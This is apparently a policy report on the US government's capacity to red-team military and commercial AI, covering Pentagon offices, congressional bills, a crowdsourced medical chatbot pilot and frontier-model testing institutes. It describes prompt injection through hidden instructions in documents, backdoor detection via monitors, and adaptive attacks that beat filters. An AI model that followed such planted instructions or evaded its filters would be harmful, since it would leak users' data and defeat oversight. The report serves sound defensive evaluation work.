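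The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon had created to help the armed forces use AI, set up a unit to collect and vet ready-made models and pass them on to other parts of the Defense Department. According to Wired's *The Pentagon Is Bolstering Its AI Systems* (2021), a machine-learning "red team" named the Test and Evaluation Group was going to probe these models. IMI's *KI* (2021), a German commentary, repeats Wired's account and doubts that the purpose was only defensive, but offers no evidence of its own. The press coverage therefore rests on one report, which describes what the group planned to do.

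Those plans covered one early part of the AI pipeline, checking ready-made models before programmes build on them. Such a check can reveal a planted backdoor or an obvious weakness, but it does not involve the vehicle, the sensor or the crew. DeHenre's article appeared seven weeks after Wired's and does not mention the group.

In 2022 the Pentagon merged the Joint AI Center into the new Chief Digital and AI Office. The group does not appear to have published any results, and it is unclear whether it remained a team after the merger.

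### The Air Force and the advice of 2023

In 2023, the National Academies put red-teaming first among the research they recommended that the Air Force carry out. They proposed two scenarios. In one, the enemy never gets past the cyber defences and uses camouflage, concealment and denial to mislead a model or influence what it learns. In the other, the enemy tries to break in and attack the model from inside. A cyber red team could handle much of the second scenario but would probably miss the first.

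The Academies also described how such a team should work with ordinary testers. The red team finds an attack, developers build a defence against it, and the testers check the defence. Backdoors need a different procedure because nobody can try every possible trigger. The testers would simulate a backdoor attack that makes the model fail and see whether a separate monitoring program detects it, so they could test the monitor without finding the enemy's actual trigger.

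However, the Air Force could follow both of the formal recommendations in that chapter without setting up a red team. The first is to fund research into how much performance a model loses when developers make it more robust. The second is to apply "zero trust" to all its AI-enabled systems, which means continuously checking every user, device and data source instead of trusting whatever is already inside the network.

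There is no public record that the Air Force has set up the red-team research or a team to do it. The Academies advised it to classify some of the work, so the lack of a record is only weak evidence that it has done neither.

The service's Test Pilot School has held a first course on testing AI, in partnership with Stanford University, in which students worked with AI robots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. In the same article, the Pentagon's first AI chief suggests that combat units may need their own qualified AI testers, because a frequently updated model cannot always go back to a central test site during a war. People with such training could help an AI red team, but they would also need to learn how an enemy attacks a model.

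### The Army's red team and its researchers

The Army already has a cyber red team at its Threat Systems Management Office. Nathaniel Bastian, then at the Army Cyber Institute, said in AFCEA's *Army Cyber Researchers Develop AI Red Teaming Capabilities* that the office had never done such work "from a counter-AI perspective". The article is undated but probably from 2024, because it mentions a 100-day Army plan on AI risks that began in March.

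Bastian thought it could take another couple of years to develop the necessary capability, which would mean about 2026. There is no public record of the office attacking an AI model since then. DARPA hoped to pass SABER's methods on to the office, which suggests that the office still needed them in 2025.

Much of the public evidence for the wider gap comes from Bastian, who also wrote in 2025 that operational AI red-teaming did not exist. He was in a good position to know, but he was also developing or proposing research to fill the gap. O'Brien and the National Academies independently support him, though their evidence is older and covers only the Air Force.

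The Army Cyber Institute is a research centre at West Point, the Army's officer academy, and gets most of its money from other military science organisations. By 2024 it had helped with data and AI red-teaming for TITAN, an Army programme for targeting intelligence. Bastian's later claim can still be right if that work did not include a test under field conditions.

By the time of the article, the institute was advising two larger programmes. One was Project Linchpin, the Army's common system for developing AI models and delivering them to units. The institute was helping it find a way to quantify the security risks of AI. A shared system is a sensible place to start because a weakness in it could affect many models at once, but a risk estimate made there would not account for the conditions in which each unit uses its model.

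The second programme, next-generation command and control, is meant to give commanders one application that runs on computers and mobile devices. Bastian's team was designing a way to assess and red-team it, because the existing exercises and playbooks did not cover systems that contain AI. He expected the risk of manipulation to grow as the software moved to smaller devices with lower-level units. He also warned that an enemy who shoots down a drone can try to reconstruct the AI model on board.

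The institute's main tool for attacking models is PROTECT, the Platform for Robustness and Operational Testing to Enhance Cybersecurity Technology. The institute developed it for an Army centre that works on communications, sensors and cyber technology. A user loads a model and its data, and the platform runs simulated attacks and produces a report of the weaknesses it finds.

PROTECT could address one of Bastian's main worries. He said that systems and their data differ so much that nobody could yet assess them all or train enough people to do so. The tool would let programme staff run the standard attacks and leave the unusual ones to specialists. The Army would still need field trials, because the platform only simulates attacks. There is no public record of how many models the institute has tested with PROTECT or how many failed.

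The institute can also simulate networks of different sizes with CyberVAN and link it to a simulation of ground combat. That could help a team estimate how a network attack would affect a battle. To red-team AI with this set-up, the team would have to add the AI models and realistic sensor data.

### The Chief Digital and AI Office

The Chief Digital and AI Office has the broadest remit of these bodies, covering AI across the whole department. Its best-known red-teaming exercise was a crowdsourced pilot that tested chatbots for military medicine. There is no comparable public record of it red-teaming the AI in a vehicle or weapon.

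Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that the department's Responsible AI Office has in practice taken on its AI assurance. Assurance means checking that a system is reliable, robust and controllable, and that its use follows the law and policy. The office began building clearer testing processes in spring 2026, but then lost staff to a buyout programme and a return-to-office order. Kane and Chaudhry do not report how many people left.

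A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, made assurance one of its four pillars. According to Kane and Chaudhry, it did not assign the work to a particular office or direct money to it, while requiring the department to deploy new models within a month. It also called for standard test methods, a plan for computing power and a reserve corps of outside technical experts. The corps could supply skills that an AI red team needs, but only if Congress pays for it and its members have security clearances, which take most of a year per engineer.

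Pressure for speed could also weaken any new testing rule. In January 2026 the Pentagon created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing requirements that are not set by law. If the Chief Digital and AI Office required a red-team test only by department policy, the board could presumably waive it for an urgent programme.

Kane and Chaudhry's essay is mostly about whether AI works as its seller claims. A red team also has to know this before it can measure the effect of an attack. They complain that the department relies on vendors' own benchmarks. The latest public figures they found for Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, come from evaluations by the 18th Airborne Corps in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. They mention no attempt to deceive Maven in those evaluations, so its accuracy against a capable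 enemy could be lower. The software may have improved since then.

Their remedy is independent testing at universities and federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres would measure accuracy on classified data, repeat adversarial tests with each new model version, and study how carefully people check the output under time pressure. They already do classified work, so they could start sooner than a new office, but they depend partly on Pentagon contracts, which would limit their independence.

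Kane and Chaudhry conclude that no part of the Pentagon can independently evaluate generative AI "at the scale the mission requires". They do not define that scale, and Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. But CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation* makes a similar criticism, describing the lack of proper evaluation and benchmarking as the core problem in the department's rapid adoption of AI.

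### The NSA's AI Security Center

In September 2023, the NSA announced its AI Security Center, whose job is to help protect the AI in national security systems and at defence companies. The center's best-known publications are guides, including one from April 2024 on deploying AI systems securely, which it wrote with other US and allied agencies.

There is no public record of the center red-teaming a military AI system. The lack of a record over several years is very weak evidence that little is happening, because NSA keeps most of its work secret.

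Section 6601 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 also directs NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by hostile states, and to identify vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain for that purpose. Red-teaming would be one way to find them, but the summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) mentions no requirement to use it.

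NSA would also be a natural choice to certify AI red teams, because it already certifies the military's cyber red teams and employs AI security specialists. It would need to add criteria for scoring whether a team can run valid trials and keep a deceived vehicle from hurting anyone. NSA has not announced any plan to certify AI red teams.

### The services' test commands

The test commands have much of what a field trial needs, including land, instruments and military crews. The Army has the Army Test and Evaluation Command, and the Air Force has one centre for developmental testing and another for operational testing.

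Some of what the commands publish about AI is about using it to run tests. In the U.S. Army's *Solving The Wrong Problem*, for example, the Army command wants AI to find a free cold chamber at one test centre when the chamber at another breaks down. Better scheduling would help an AI red team get the hundreds of runs it needs, but it would not help the team work out how to attack a model.

There is no public record of these commands routinely running adversarial trials against AI models. A command with a suitable range could host such a trial if someone else supplied the attackers, which is roughly how cyber red teams take part in operational tests now.

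They would also need to join a programme early. In a December 2025 report on testing policy, GAO, the congressional auditor, made 13 recommendations, including that the department involve testers when it plans how to buy a system. The department fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. For an AI-enabled system, the purchase contract sets how much access a red team gets to the model.

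Automation is unlikely to make up for missing testers soon. War on the Rocks (2025) reported that few automated testing projects had shown true operational testing under changing battlefield conditions. It warned that cutting human testers before reliable tools exist could leave the armed forces without either.

### The operational testing office

DOT&E relies on other organisations to carry out the attacks, but it must consider them. A January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, which the National Academies quote, requires DOT&E to evaluate whether such weapons have met testing standards under realistic conditions, "including potential adversary action". This duty applies only to weapons on DOT&E's oversight list.

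Defense Secretary Hegseth reorganised the office on 27 May 2025. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. As of May 2026, it had not given Congress an analysis to support the change.

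Reports of the size of the cut differ because they use different counts. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the office had 94 employees and would keep 46, a cut of 51 per cent. A letter from members of the armed services committees (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) uses GAO's count of authorised civilian posts, which fell from 126 to 30, a cut of 76 per cent. The 126 posts probably include vacant ones, since The Washington Times counted only 82 civilians at work. Neither count includes the contractors whose support Hegseth also ended.

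According to the same letter, the oversight list shrank from 265 programmes to 173. The 173 programmes that DOT&E reported in September 2025, months after the order, were therefore those left after the cuts. Breaking Defense's account had suggested that 173 was the number before them.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes the effects on the remaining staff. Staff who assess individual programmes told the auditors that they had been given more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They lost access to test data for about two months when a support contract stopped, and they had fewer secure rooms for classified work. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. These accounts come from people who had lost colleagues, and GAO describes a higher risk of missed faults but does not identify a weapon that went into service with one. The report is still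 strong evidence of reduced capacity, because the auditors also had the staffing figures.

None of these findings is specifically about AI, but an official with too many programmes in unfamiliar fields will have trouble judging an AI red team's report.

Some AI-enabled systems may never come under DOT&E oversight. The middle tier of acquisition is a faster route for prototyping and fielding equipment. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route were on DOT&E's oversight list. DOT&E staff told GAO that the services could use the route to avoid some operational tests. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), GAO made no formal recommendations but asked whether Congress should write the route into DOT&E's legal mandate.

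By 31 July 2026 the department had removed all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports from the office's website, according to the lawmakers' letter. Those reports have been one of the main public sources on military red teams and on how weapons fare against them. Without the reports, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a body has done nothing or has stopped publishing.

### What Congress has ordered

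The fiscal 2026 defence authorisation act requires much work on AI security, but its published summaries mention no AI red team. Section 1507 bars the secretary from eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests unless he first gives Congress a certification. This would probably protect AI specialists placed inside those teams, but it might not cover a separate AI red team.

Section 1512 requires a security policy for all the department's AI, covering dangers such as data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorised access. Section 1513 requires a framework of security practices for the companies that develop or host that AI, including protection against adversarial tampering. The department has to weigh the security benefits against slower development. Both sections could create work for AI red teams, since somebody has to test the protections, but a system's owner could also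 try to comply through paperwork alone.

Section 1533 creates a team under the Chief Digital and AI Office to write a common framework for assessing AI models. Section 1534 creates a task force on AI sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments where people can try models without affecting live systems. Section 1535 creates a steering committee on the future of advanced AI.

The assessment team is the most relevant to testing, but its timetable is slow. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, list the deadlines as June 2026 for creating the team, June 2027 for the framework and January 2028 for assessing the major AI systems already in use. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold point out that this threshold could exclude powerful systems with few users. A detector on a small fleet of drones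 might be excluded, even though its errors could kill someone.

Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had established none of the three bodies, although every deadline for doing so had passed. Basumallik and colleagues said only that they had found no public sign of the steering committee by the end of June, and noted that the law does not require the department to announce it. Unless Kane and Chaudhry had information from inside the Pentagon, the evidence does not rule out that the department set up the committee without announcing it.

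The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a subcommittee's proposal for a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the department. Such a programme could help apply a red team's finding about one weapon to others that use the same model. Another section would update the policy on autonomous weapons and on AI that influences the use of force, with rules for testing them and for quickly revalidating them after changes. A third would speed up the approval of AI models for the department's shared platforms. The House and Senate had not yet agreed on a final act in mid-November 2026, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

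| Body | Remit | Public evidence of activity | Known gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AI Center's Test and Evaluation Group | Probe ready-made models for the department | Plan reported in 2021 | No public record of results or of its fate after the 2022 merger |
| Air Force | Test and protect its own AI-enabled systems | First Test Pilot School course on AI | No capacity in 2021, according to O'Brien; no public record of a red team since |
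| Army Threat Systems Management Office | Play the enemy in Army tests and exercises | Cyber red-teaming | No capacity for counter-AI work in about 2024, according to Bastian; no public record since |
| Army Cyber Institute | Research and advice for Army programmes | PROTECT; AI red-teaming help for TITAN; advice to Linchpin and next-generation command and control | No public record of test results or of attacks in the field |
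| Chief Digital and AI Office | AI policy, adoption and assurance across the department | Crowdsourced chatbot pilot; work on test processes | Too little capacity, according to Kane and Chaudhry; no public record of attacks on vehicles or weapons |
| NSA's AI Security Center | Security of AI in national security systems and defence companies | Published guidance | No public record of red-teaming; most NSA work is secret |
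| Service test commands | Developmental and operational trials | Ranges and crews; use of AI to help run tests | No public record of regular adversarial trials against AI models |
| DOT&E | Oversee operational tests, including those of autonomous weapons | Evaluations of weapons and their cyber defences | Reduced capacity, according to GAO; annual reports no longer on its website |

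## Red-teaming chatbots and general-purpose models for military use

An army has much less control over a chatbot than over a drone it orders. It can specify the training data for the drone's detector, keep one version of the software for years and test the drone on a range. With a chatbot, the defence ministry buys access to a generative model that a company trained mainly for other customers, on data the company chose and may not disclose.

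If a red team finds a flaw in such a model, the ministry can report it to the supplier, add a filter, forbid certain uses or switch to another model, but its own engineers cannot retrain the model. A test result applies only to the version tested, and the supplier may replace the model every few months or change its filters in between. Attack success rates differed widely between models in the agent competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, so a replacement can change the risk considerably. The ministry could ask the supplier to freeze one version, but it would then miss security improvements.

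A chatbot that only answers questions also does a different kind of harm, usually through a person who trusts a bad answer or by revealing data to someone who should not see it. For example, a logistics officer might ask how much fuel a convoy needs and get a confidently stated wrong figure, with no enemy involved. Or an enemy might send a document with a hidden instruction that makes the chatbot summarising it add details from the officer's other files to an outgoing message. This second failure is called indirect prompt injection, and a cyber team could help test for it.

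Several organisations usually control parts of the same service, which limits what each can test and repair:

| Part of the service | Who can usually change it | What a red team would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and weights | The developer | Backdoors, dangerous knowledge, systematic errors |
| Hidden instructions and filters | The developer, a reseller or the ministry | Ways for users or planted text to get round them |
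| Servers and accounts | The cloud company and the ministry | Conventional break-ins |
| Connected files and software tools | The ministry | Prompt injection, leaks between users, harmful actions |
| Staff training and working rules | The ministry | Wrong answers that users accept |

### The pilot in military medicine

On 2 January 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced the results of a Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming (CAIRT) pilot on chatbots in military medicine. Humane Intelligence, which specialises in evaluating algorithms, ran the pilot, according to the department's announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. Its partners were the Defense Health Agency and the office that manages the military's healthcare software. The pilot was the latest of several tests in the CAIRT programme, according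 to Andrea Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*.

More than 200 volunteers took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. They compared how well three popular language models summarised clinical notes and gave medical advice as chatbots. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025) adds that they used fictional cases to protect patients' privacy. The organisers hid the models' identities to prevent bias, and a spokesperson did not name the models afterwards.

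The participants produced more than 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases". The department disclosed only that some involved demographic bias that could affect military healthcare. It did not explain what counted as a finding, whether two reports of the same error counted as two findings, or whether anyone checked the reports. Some coverage, including MeriTalk's *CDAO Identifies More Than 800 Medical AI Vulnerabilities*, nevertheless dropped the word "potential".

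The office planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future products, and to write a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. Matthew Johnson, who led the work, called the programme a "pathfinder" that would generate a mass of test data and help validate ways of reducing the risks (CDO Magazine, *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, 2025).

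The datasets may be more useful than the findings. The organisers could build one by storing each fictional case with a description of an acceptable answer, then give the same cases to every new model. A hospital could use such a test long after the three original models had gone out of service. But the cases would reflect what went wrong with those models, so a newer one might pass them all and fail in other ways. A supplier that obtained the dataset could also train its model on the answers.

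### What clinicians can find

Suppose a chatbot summarises a soldier's medical record clearly and accurately but leaves out a penicillin allergy. A cyber team would see a normal login and a fluent answer, whereas a doctor would check for allergies because the next decision may depend on them. Clinicians can also recognise a dose that is safe for most adults but dangerous for a patient with kidney disease, or advice that assumes a fully equipped hospital when the patient is at a remote outpost.

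Red-teamers can test for demographic bias by changing one detail at a time. A tester might describe the same chest pain in a man and a woman of the same age, then compare how urgently the chatbot recommends an examination. A single difference could be due to chance, so the tester has to repeat both versions many times. A clinician must also judge whether a difference is medically justified.

The hospital would need cyber testers as well as clinicians. Fictional cases cannot show whether a chatbot connected to real medical records would reveal one patient's record to another patient's doctor, and few clinicians would think of hiding an instruction in a referral letter to see whether the chatbot follows it. Both groups should test the complete service that staff will use.

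### Why 800 findings do not give a failure rate

The department did not publish how many answers the participants checked, so readers can't convert the 800 findings into a rate. If 200 people had each checked 20 answers and every finding came from a different answer, the rate would be 20 per cent. With 100 answers each, it would be 4 per cent. The department also did not break the findings down by model and task, so the total doesn't show which model did best.

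Even with those numbers, the rate would only reflect errors found by people searching for failures. Doctors in an ordinary clinic ask more routine questions, which may produce fewer errors, but they are in a hurry and may notice fewer of them. The total presumably includes both trivial and dangerous mistakes.

Drawing a random sample of realistic notes and defining a serious error in advance would give a better measure of the failure rate. Two clinicians would score each summary separately, without knowing which model wrote it. If they found 12 serious errors in 600 summaries, the estimated rate would be 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 3.5 per cent. This would take more of the clinicians' time for each model than an open search and would probably find fewer unusual failures.

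Organisers could still use the open search to estimate how many flaws the testers missed. Suppose they split the crowd into two groups that work separately. Each group finds 500 distinct flaws, and 200 of these are the same, so the combined total is 800. The second group has found 40 per cent of the first group's flaws. If it also found 40 per cent of all flaws, there would be about 1,250 in total, and 450 would remain undiscovered. The true number would probably be higher, since both groups tend to find the easy flaws first. Organisers can make this estimate only if they record who found each flaw, which takes little effort.

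### A common test system for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies

In March 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, published a request for proposals named MYSTIC DEPOT with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. They wanted an evaluation harness to test models continuously. An evaluation harness is software that connects to an AI system, gives it tasks, records and scores its answers, and reports the results. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’ to standardize testing* (2026) describes it as a shared tool for many programmes, able to run in classified clouds and on computers with no outside connection.

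The harness would address frequent updates by automatically taking in new models and continuing to monitor them. The two offices also wanted a method for writing benchmarks at every level from unclassified to top secret. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* (2026), these benchmarks had to set fair baselines using open models and resist gaming, such as a supplier training a model on the test questions. Peck, a correspondent for Defense News, quotes a requirement that the system give no systematic advantage to any vendor or type of model.

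For red-teaming, the harness would automatically send adversarial prompts and run known attack patterns. A supplier could apparently meet that requirement with a fixed list of attacks, which would be a poor test. The two defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* held against such a list but not against a program that revised its attacks. The harness would therefore need an attacking program that learns from each refusal, and human experts who sometimes try to beat that program's results. Automatic scoring also has limits, because a program can easily check whether a secret code word leaked but may be unable to assess whether a casualty evacuation plan is sound.

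The harness also had to simulate what the military calls denied, degraded, intermittent or limited networks. A tester might delay the connection by several seconds, drop half the data or cut the link while the chatbot is looking up a document. The chatbot should then report that it couldn't open the document. If it invents a plausible answer instead, the user might trust it because earlier answers had cited real files. The chatbot may also become easier to attack if a safety filter runs on a distant server and the system continues without it when the connection fails.

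Finally, the harness had to compare people working alone, the AI working alone and the two together. This matters because a fairly accurate model can still make its users perform worse. Suppose staff complete 78 of 100 planning tasks correctly by themselves and 66 with a chatbot that has received misleading documents. The chatbot appears to have caused errors, but with 100 tasks in each group, the margin of error on that 12-point difference is also about 12 points. With 400 tasks in each group, it falls to about six. The offices also wanted subject experts to assess workload and usability, since an assistant that needs constant checking may save no time.

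Companies had until 24 March to respond, less than two weeks after the announcement. DIU has not publicly named a winner. It may have chosen one privately, so this is only weak evidence that nobody is building the system.

### GenAI.mil is already in use

In December 2025, without waiting for the harness, the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a website through which it planned to give more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial generative models. The first was Google's Gemini. The department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

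All three services have cleared Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest authorisation for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data. This clearance covers how securely a system stores and processes data, and provides little evidence about whether the chatbot's answers are correct or whether a planted document can mislead it. There appears to be no published red-team result for GenAI.mil, although the department or the suppliers may have tested it privately.

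With so many potential users, even rare failures matter. If one in ten of 3 million people asked one question a day, and one answer in 1,000 contained a serious error, the platform would produce 300 serious errors a day. Many would do no harm, because somebody would notice them or the question would not matter much. To learn how many errors go unnoticed, the department could insert known errors into a sample of training tasks and count how often staff catch them.

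ChatGPT's military version is for unclassified work on planning, policy, logistics and administration. Users can upload files and create custom versions for repeated jobs, such as filling in travel forms. Each custom version adds instructions and perhaps files that a central red team has never seen. The team could not test every custom version, so it would have to focus on the limits that apply to all of them, especially whose files the chatbot can open and where it can send data.

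Deployment has also begun to move onto classified networks. In May 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI there "for lawful operational use". Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, gives no details of any testing. On a classified network, outsiders have less chance to plant a document, but a leak between users could be more damaging. The developer may also have few staff cleared to review a failed conversation.

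NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, allows a month for deploying a new model. An automated harness could rerun its old attacks in that time, but recruiting 200 clinicians and checking their reports would probably take longer. The department could release a new model first for low-risk tasks, and allow medical advice or operational planning only after specialists have tested it. The early release would also give testers real questions to draw on when they design the next round.

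### Who has to secure the model?

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said on 4 June 2026 that AI companies had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about the weaponisation potential of their models. He was talking about models that could serve as cyber weapons, and gave Anthropic's Mythos as an example (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). He did not discuss who should test the chatbots on GenAI.mil, so his remark is weak evidence of the Pentagon's view on that question.

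In the best-known dispute with a supplier, Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and use in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026 and ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. In late August a federal district judge ruled the designation and the related actions illegal, but the litigation continued. The eight companies in the May agreements accepted lawful operational use as the standard.

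Contractual limits on use also reduce the amount of testing needed. If a contract forbids connecting a model to a weapon, nobody has to test whether an enemy could make it choose the wrong target. If the contract allows every lawful use, the department has to test each important use, because a supplier's general tests cannot cover them all.

The supplier and the department also have to agree on safeguards. A filter that stops the public from getting help with a cyberattack would also stop a military cyber unit that is legally authorised to carry one out. If the supplier removes the filter for that unit, somebody has to test the altered version and make sure that other users cannot access it. The supplier knows the filter best, but it needs the department to identify the users who need it removed.

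It makes sense to make each organisation responsible for the parts it can change. The developer would look for backdoors and protect the weights, and the department would test the connected files, the permissions and the work of its own staff. But a prompt injection can involve all of these at once, so the department also needs a red team that attacks the complete service and a contractual right to information and repairs from the supplier. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that the Pentagon set safety thresholds during procurement and continue its benchmark tests after purchase, which would give such a contract measurable terms.

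The company selling a chatbot service may not have developed the model, which makes red-teaming harder. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued contract templates to enforce the Trump administration's rules on truthful and politically neutral language models. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) reports that, under the White House memorandum behind the templates, a reseller may have to disclose the extra controls it places on a model, including hidden instructions, filters and further training. The information available will vary with the reseller's relationship to the developer. The rules are meant for political neutrality, but a red team could also use these disclosures to work out whether a failure came from the model or from the reseller's controls. The memorandum does not bind national security systems, where the department may need this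 information most.

A 2025 US Senate draft of the defence bill would have let the defence secretary amend procurement rules to impose security requirements on companies that develop, store or host AI for the department, according to Akin Gump's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*.

### The Senate bills

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026 (S. 5601) on 29 September. The bill would make large AI suppliers report their security practices and problems to the Pentagon. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), it covers companies that have or are seeking at least $100 million in Defense Department contracts for AI. To be covered, they must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three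 years, or use a model from a company that did.

These suppliers would have to report how they vet staff, control access and prevent theft of model weights. They would submit this information with each bid and confirm it at least every 90 days. They would also report sabotage, unauthorised access, past evasions of safeguards and actions a model took without a prompt. They would have 72 hours to report incidents that pose an acute national security risk, and seven days to report material vulnerabilities or worrying model behaviour.

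An AI red team could use such reports as intelligence. If a supplier reported that attackers had bypassed its filters, the Pentagon's testers could try the same method on GenAI.mil within days. However, the bill is about reporting, and published accounts of it mention no duty to red-team a model before use. Suppliers can also report only the problems they discover, so a company that tests less may have less to report.

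Gillibrand's earlier bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 2 June), goes further on testing. The military would have to test AI systems under realistic conditions, "including adversarial conditions where feasible", before using them for certain high-consequence purposes. A senior official would then have to give written approval, and monitoring would continue after deployment. The listed purposes include support for lethal targeting, autonomous weapons and cyber operations with effects outside the department's own systems. A chatbot for travel forms would not be covered, and medical advice would probably be covered only if the secretary decided that it carried a material risk of death or serious harm.

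The June bill's list of incidents also fits the way commercial chatbots work, because it includes tampering with hidden instructions, safety filters, monitoring systems and the mechanism for updating a model. An attacker who altered an update could affect every user at once without accessing the Pentagon's own servers.

Neither bill is law. S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and no vote has been reported. Its main ideas could still pass as part of the annual defence bill. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks describes work on a reporting duty in that bill. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the defence secretary issue voluntary guidance to AI suppliers on insider threats, which is another part of the Senate proposal. Congress was still negotiating the final text when Defense Daily's *HASC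 Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* described the talks. If the reporting duty passed in December with its current 180-day deadline for regulations, suppliers might not have to file their first reports until mid-2027.

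## Civilian government bodies that test frontier models

The companies that supply the Pentagon's chatbots also let civilian government bodies test their most capable models, often before release. The two best-known bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British technology ministry, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the federal standards body. They mostly test the model itself, before a buyer has connected it to files, software tools or weapons.

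### How the institutes get access

Neither body can compel a company to hand over a model. CAISI relies on agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in 2024. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The two older agreements continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes these five companies as all the major US frontier developers, but Meta is not among them.

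The agreements let CAISI test a model before its release and again afterwards. Developers often supply versions with weakened or removed safeguards. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. Experts from other agencies can join through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also allow tests in classified environments, where officials can compare a model's answers with secret information.

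AISI also depends on developers' cooperation. As a trusted partner, it can switch off their cyber classifiers, the filters that stop models from helping with cyberattacks.

Both bodies need staff who know frontier models well, and such people have often worked for the companies that build them. Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, gave up his Anthropic shares and moved across the country to become CAISI's director in April 2026. He lost the job after four days. According to press reports cited by Tom's Hardware, White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that his successor had resigned after a few months and that the head of NIST had been acting director since. AP puts CAISI's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's.

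The findings go to the developers, who decide what to change, and to other parts of government. AISI also publishes some of its results. CAISI used to publish reports on the safety of certain systems but stopped, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

### Nuclear specialists, CISA and the June 2026 order

Some tests need knowledge that neither institute has. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, began working with Anthropic in 2024 to test whether its Claude models reveal dangerous nuclear knowledge. Much of that knowledge is secret, so a company's own testers may not recognise a correct answer, and an official who corrected the model's answers in front of them could reveal secrets.

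President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its section on testing covers only cyber capabilities, and the order assigns no task to the nuclear agency. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian federal networks, 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to a very capable model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

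| Body | Tasks under the June 2026 order |
|---|---|
| NSA | Helps design the tests and the framework; its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" |
| CISA | Helps design the tests and the framework; issues directives on defending civilian federal systems; helps agencies and infrastructure operators get defensive tools |
| Treasury | Helps design the tests and the framework; sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and their repair |
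| NIST | Advises on the tests and the framework |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | None |

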